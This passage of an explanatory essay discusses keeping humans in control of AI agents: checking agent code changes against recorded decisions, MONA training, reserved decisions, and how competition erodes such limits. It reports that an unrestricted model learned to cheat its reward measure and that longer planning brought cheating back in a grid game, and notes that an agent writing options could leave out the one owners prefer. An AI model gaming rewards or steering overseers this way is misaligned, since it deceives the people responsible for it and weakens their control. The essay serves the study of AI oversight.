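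For example, a team might decide not to store prices on customers' devices and record the reason. Months later, someone asks an agent to make the site faster, and it does so by storing prices there. The new code is fast and passes every test, so a reviewer who didn't know about the decision would approve it. Checking the change against the list of recorded decisions reveals the conflict. The team then either rejects the change or replaces the old decision with a new one that explains why the reason no longer applies.

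Gholinejad uses a simple model to show why reading every change stops working. Suppose each change relies on five facts about the project, and each fact has a 5% chance of being out of date. About 23% of changes then rely on at least one outdated fact, though not all of those will be wrong. Suppose also that people can read 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the affected ones they read.

| Changes a day | How the team checks them | Affected changes | Affected changes that get through |
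|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | People read all of them | 23 | 5 |
| 1,000 | People read 100 of them | 226 | 208 |
| 1,000 | Gates check all of them and catch 90% | 226 | 23 |
| 1,000 | The same, but only 1% of facts are out of date | 49 | 5 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real team. In the model, a tenfold increase in output makes human reading nearly useless, and automatic checks can restore the original safety only if the recorded facts are also more up to date, because a check can't catch a change that agrees with an outdated record.

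Keeping records up to date seems difficult. Gholinejad examined 452 of the most popular public code projects on GitHub and found that nearly half had files of instructions for AI agents. In a typical file that named locations in the project, 9.5% to 22% of those locations didn't exist, depending on how one counts. Some of the missing locations may be files that the software creates later, so the figure is only a rough sign of outdated instructions.

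Gholinejad has built a tool based on these ideas but reports no measured effect. In the tool's first release, the AI agent itself does the review against the list, so a team that didn't trust the agent would still need an independent checker.

Gholinejad also argues that an agent may have no right to make a choice even if it foresees the results more accurately than the engineers, because the project's owners answer for the costs, the risks and their obligations to others. As agents improve, humans should therefore keep authority over the same decisions, but exercising it should take less effort. Because the argument is about who is entitled to decide, like a patient's right to refuse an operation, better performance by the agent doesn't refute it. But if the agent writes the options, the owners may have less influence than the arrangement suggests, since the agent can leave out the one they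 would have preferred.

### Whether a restricted system is still worth using

An obvious objection to all these limits is that people build highly capable systems to make decisions they couldn't make themselves. If a system may do only what its overseers understand, the overseers might as well do the work.

The best example for the objection is AlphaGo's "Move 37" in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Limiting a software team's agents to the rate at which people can read would also mean giving up 900 of every 1,000 changes in the example above.

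However, overseers can often recognise a good plan that they could not have produced. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseers' approval reflects how well an expert would do from each position, a system trained perfectly with MONA does at least as well as the expert and can do better. For example, a chess student who asks a master to rate every legal move and plays the highest-rated one may beat the master, who normally considers only a few moves.

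Some of the apparent loss in performance also isn't real. In the programming experiment, the unrestricted model scored higher only on the measure it had learned to cheat, and the restricted model wrote better code. A company that chose between them by measured reward would have kept the worse model.

Overseers also don't need to restrict decisions whose results they can check. Anyone can verify the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, so forbidding the AI model to search in ways people couldn't follow would have gained nothing. AlphaGo's move is similar, because the rules of Go determine who has won. The objection is therefore strongest for decisions like these, which least need limits.

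When overseers can't check results in time, whether to allow decisions they can't understand depends on how often those decisions are harmful. Suppose each good decision is worth $5,000 and each harmful one costs $200,000. Allowing them is profitable on average only if fewer than about 2.4% are harmful. Overseers may have no reliable way to measure that percentage, since they can't tell the harmful decisions from the good ones. A cautious overseer would forbid them all, and would give up large gains if only 0.1% were harmful.

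Farquhar and colleagues recommend against training today's systems with MONA, because they think these systems can do only limited harm and developers can still detect most cheating. They make an exception for safety properties where even rare hidden failures are unacceptable.

### Whether competition would remove the limits

A limit on what an AI system can decide may benefit society overall but lose money for the company that adopts it. Suppose a limit costs a company $1 million a year in lost performance and prevents a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $300 million of damage. The limit prevents an average of $3 million of damage a year. But if the company would have to pay for only $50 million of the damage, the limit saves the company an average of only $500,000 a year, which is less than it costs. A rival that had already dropped the limit would add to the pressure to drop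 it by offering a better or cheaper product.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists competitive deployment as its own route to catastrophe, alongside misaligned systems, misuse and organisational failure. Gholinejad thinks the strongest objection to the whole approach is that teams will turn off controls that slow them down. In response, Gholinejad proposes automating the checks and asking people only about decisions, which are much rarer than changes. But Gholinejad acknowledges that the number of warnings about outdated records may grow as fast as the number of changes, which could cause approval fatigue in the people who handle them.

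Competition may also weaken a limit without anyone openly removing it. A company can reduce a quantilizer's *q* from 1% to 0.1%, which immediately improves its results but makes the worst-case harm ten times as high. It can also lengthen the period over which a system plans. In the grid game, this tended to improve performance at first, but a long enough period brought back the cheating. Or it can give an agent another permission each time the agent has to wait for a person. The gains from these changes are visible, but the added risk may go unnoticed for years.

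Companies sometimes accept such losses, as OpenAI did when it paused training in 2026 even though this delayed its research. But that pause followed a serious security problem and lasted weeks. A permanent limit has to stay in place through long periods when nothing goes wrong and the limit seems to achieve nothing.

A law that applies to every competitor would remove much of the advantage of dropping a limit. Reserved decisions suit legislation best, because a law can name a decision and the person who must make it, and a court can check whether that person made it. An inspector would find it much harder to tell whether a company had chosen a sensible *q* or a trustworthy set of actions. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating decisions to AI need not lead to a permanent loss of human influence if people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system and have institutions that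 can change the arrangement. A company that has dismissed everyone who could do the work without the system may keep the legal right to decide but have no practical way to refuse what the system recommends.
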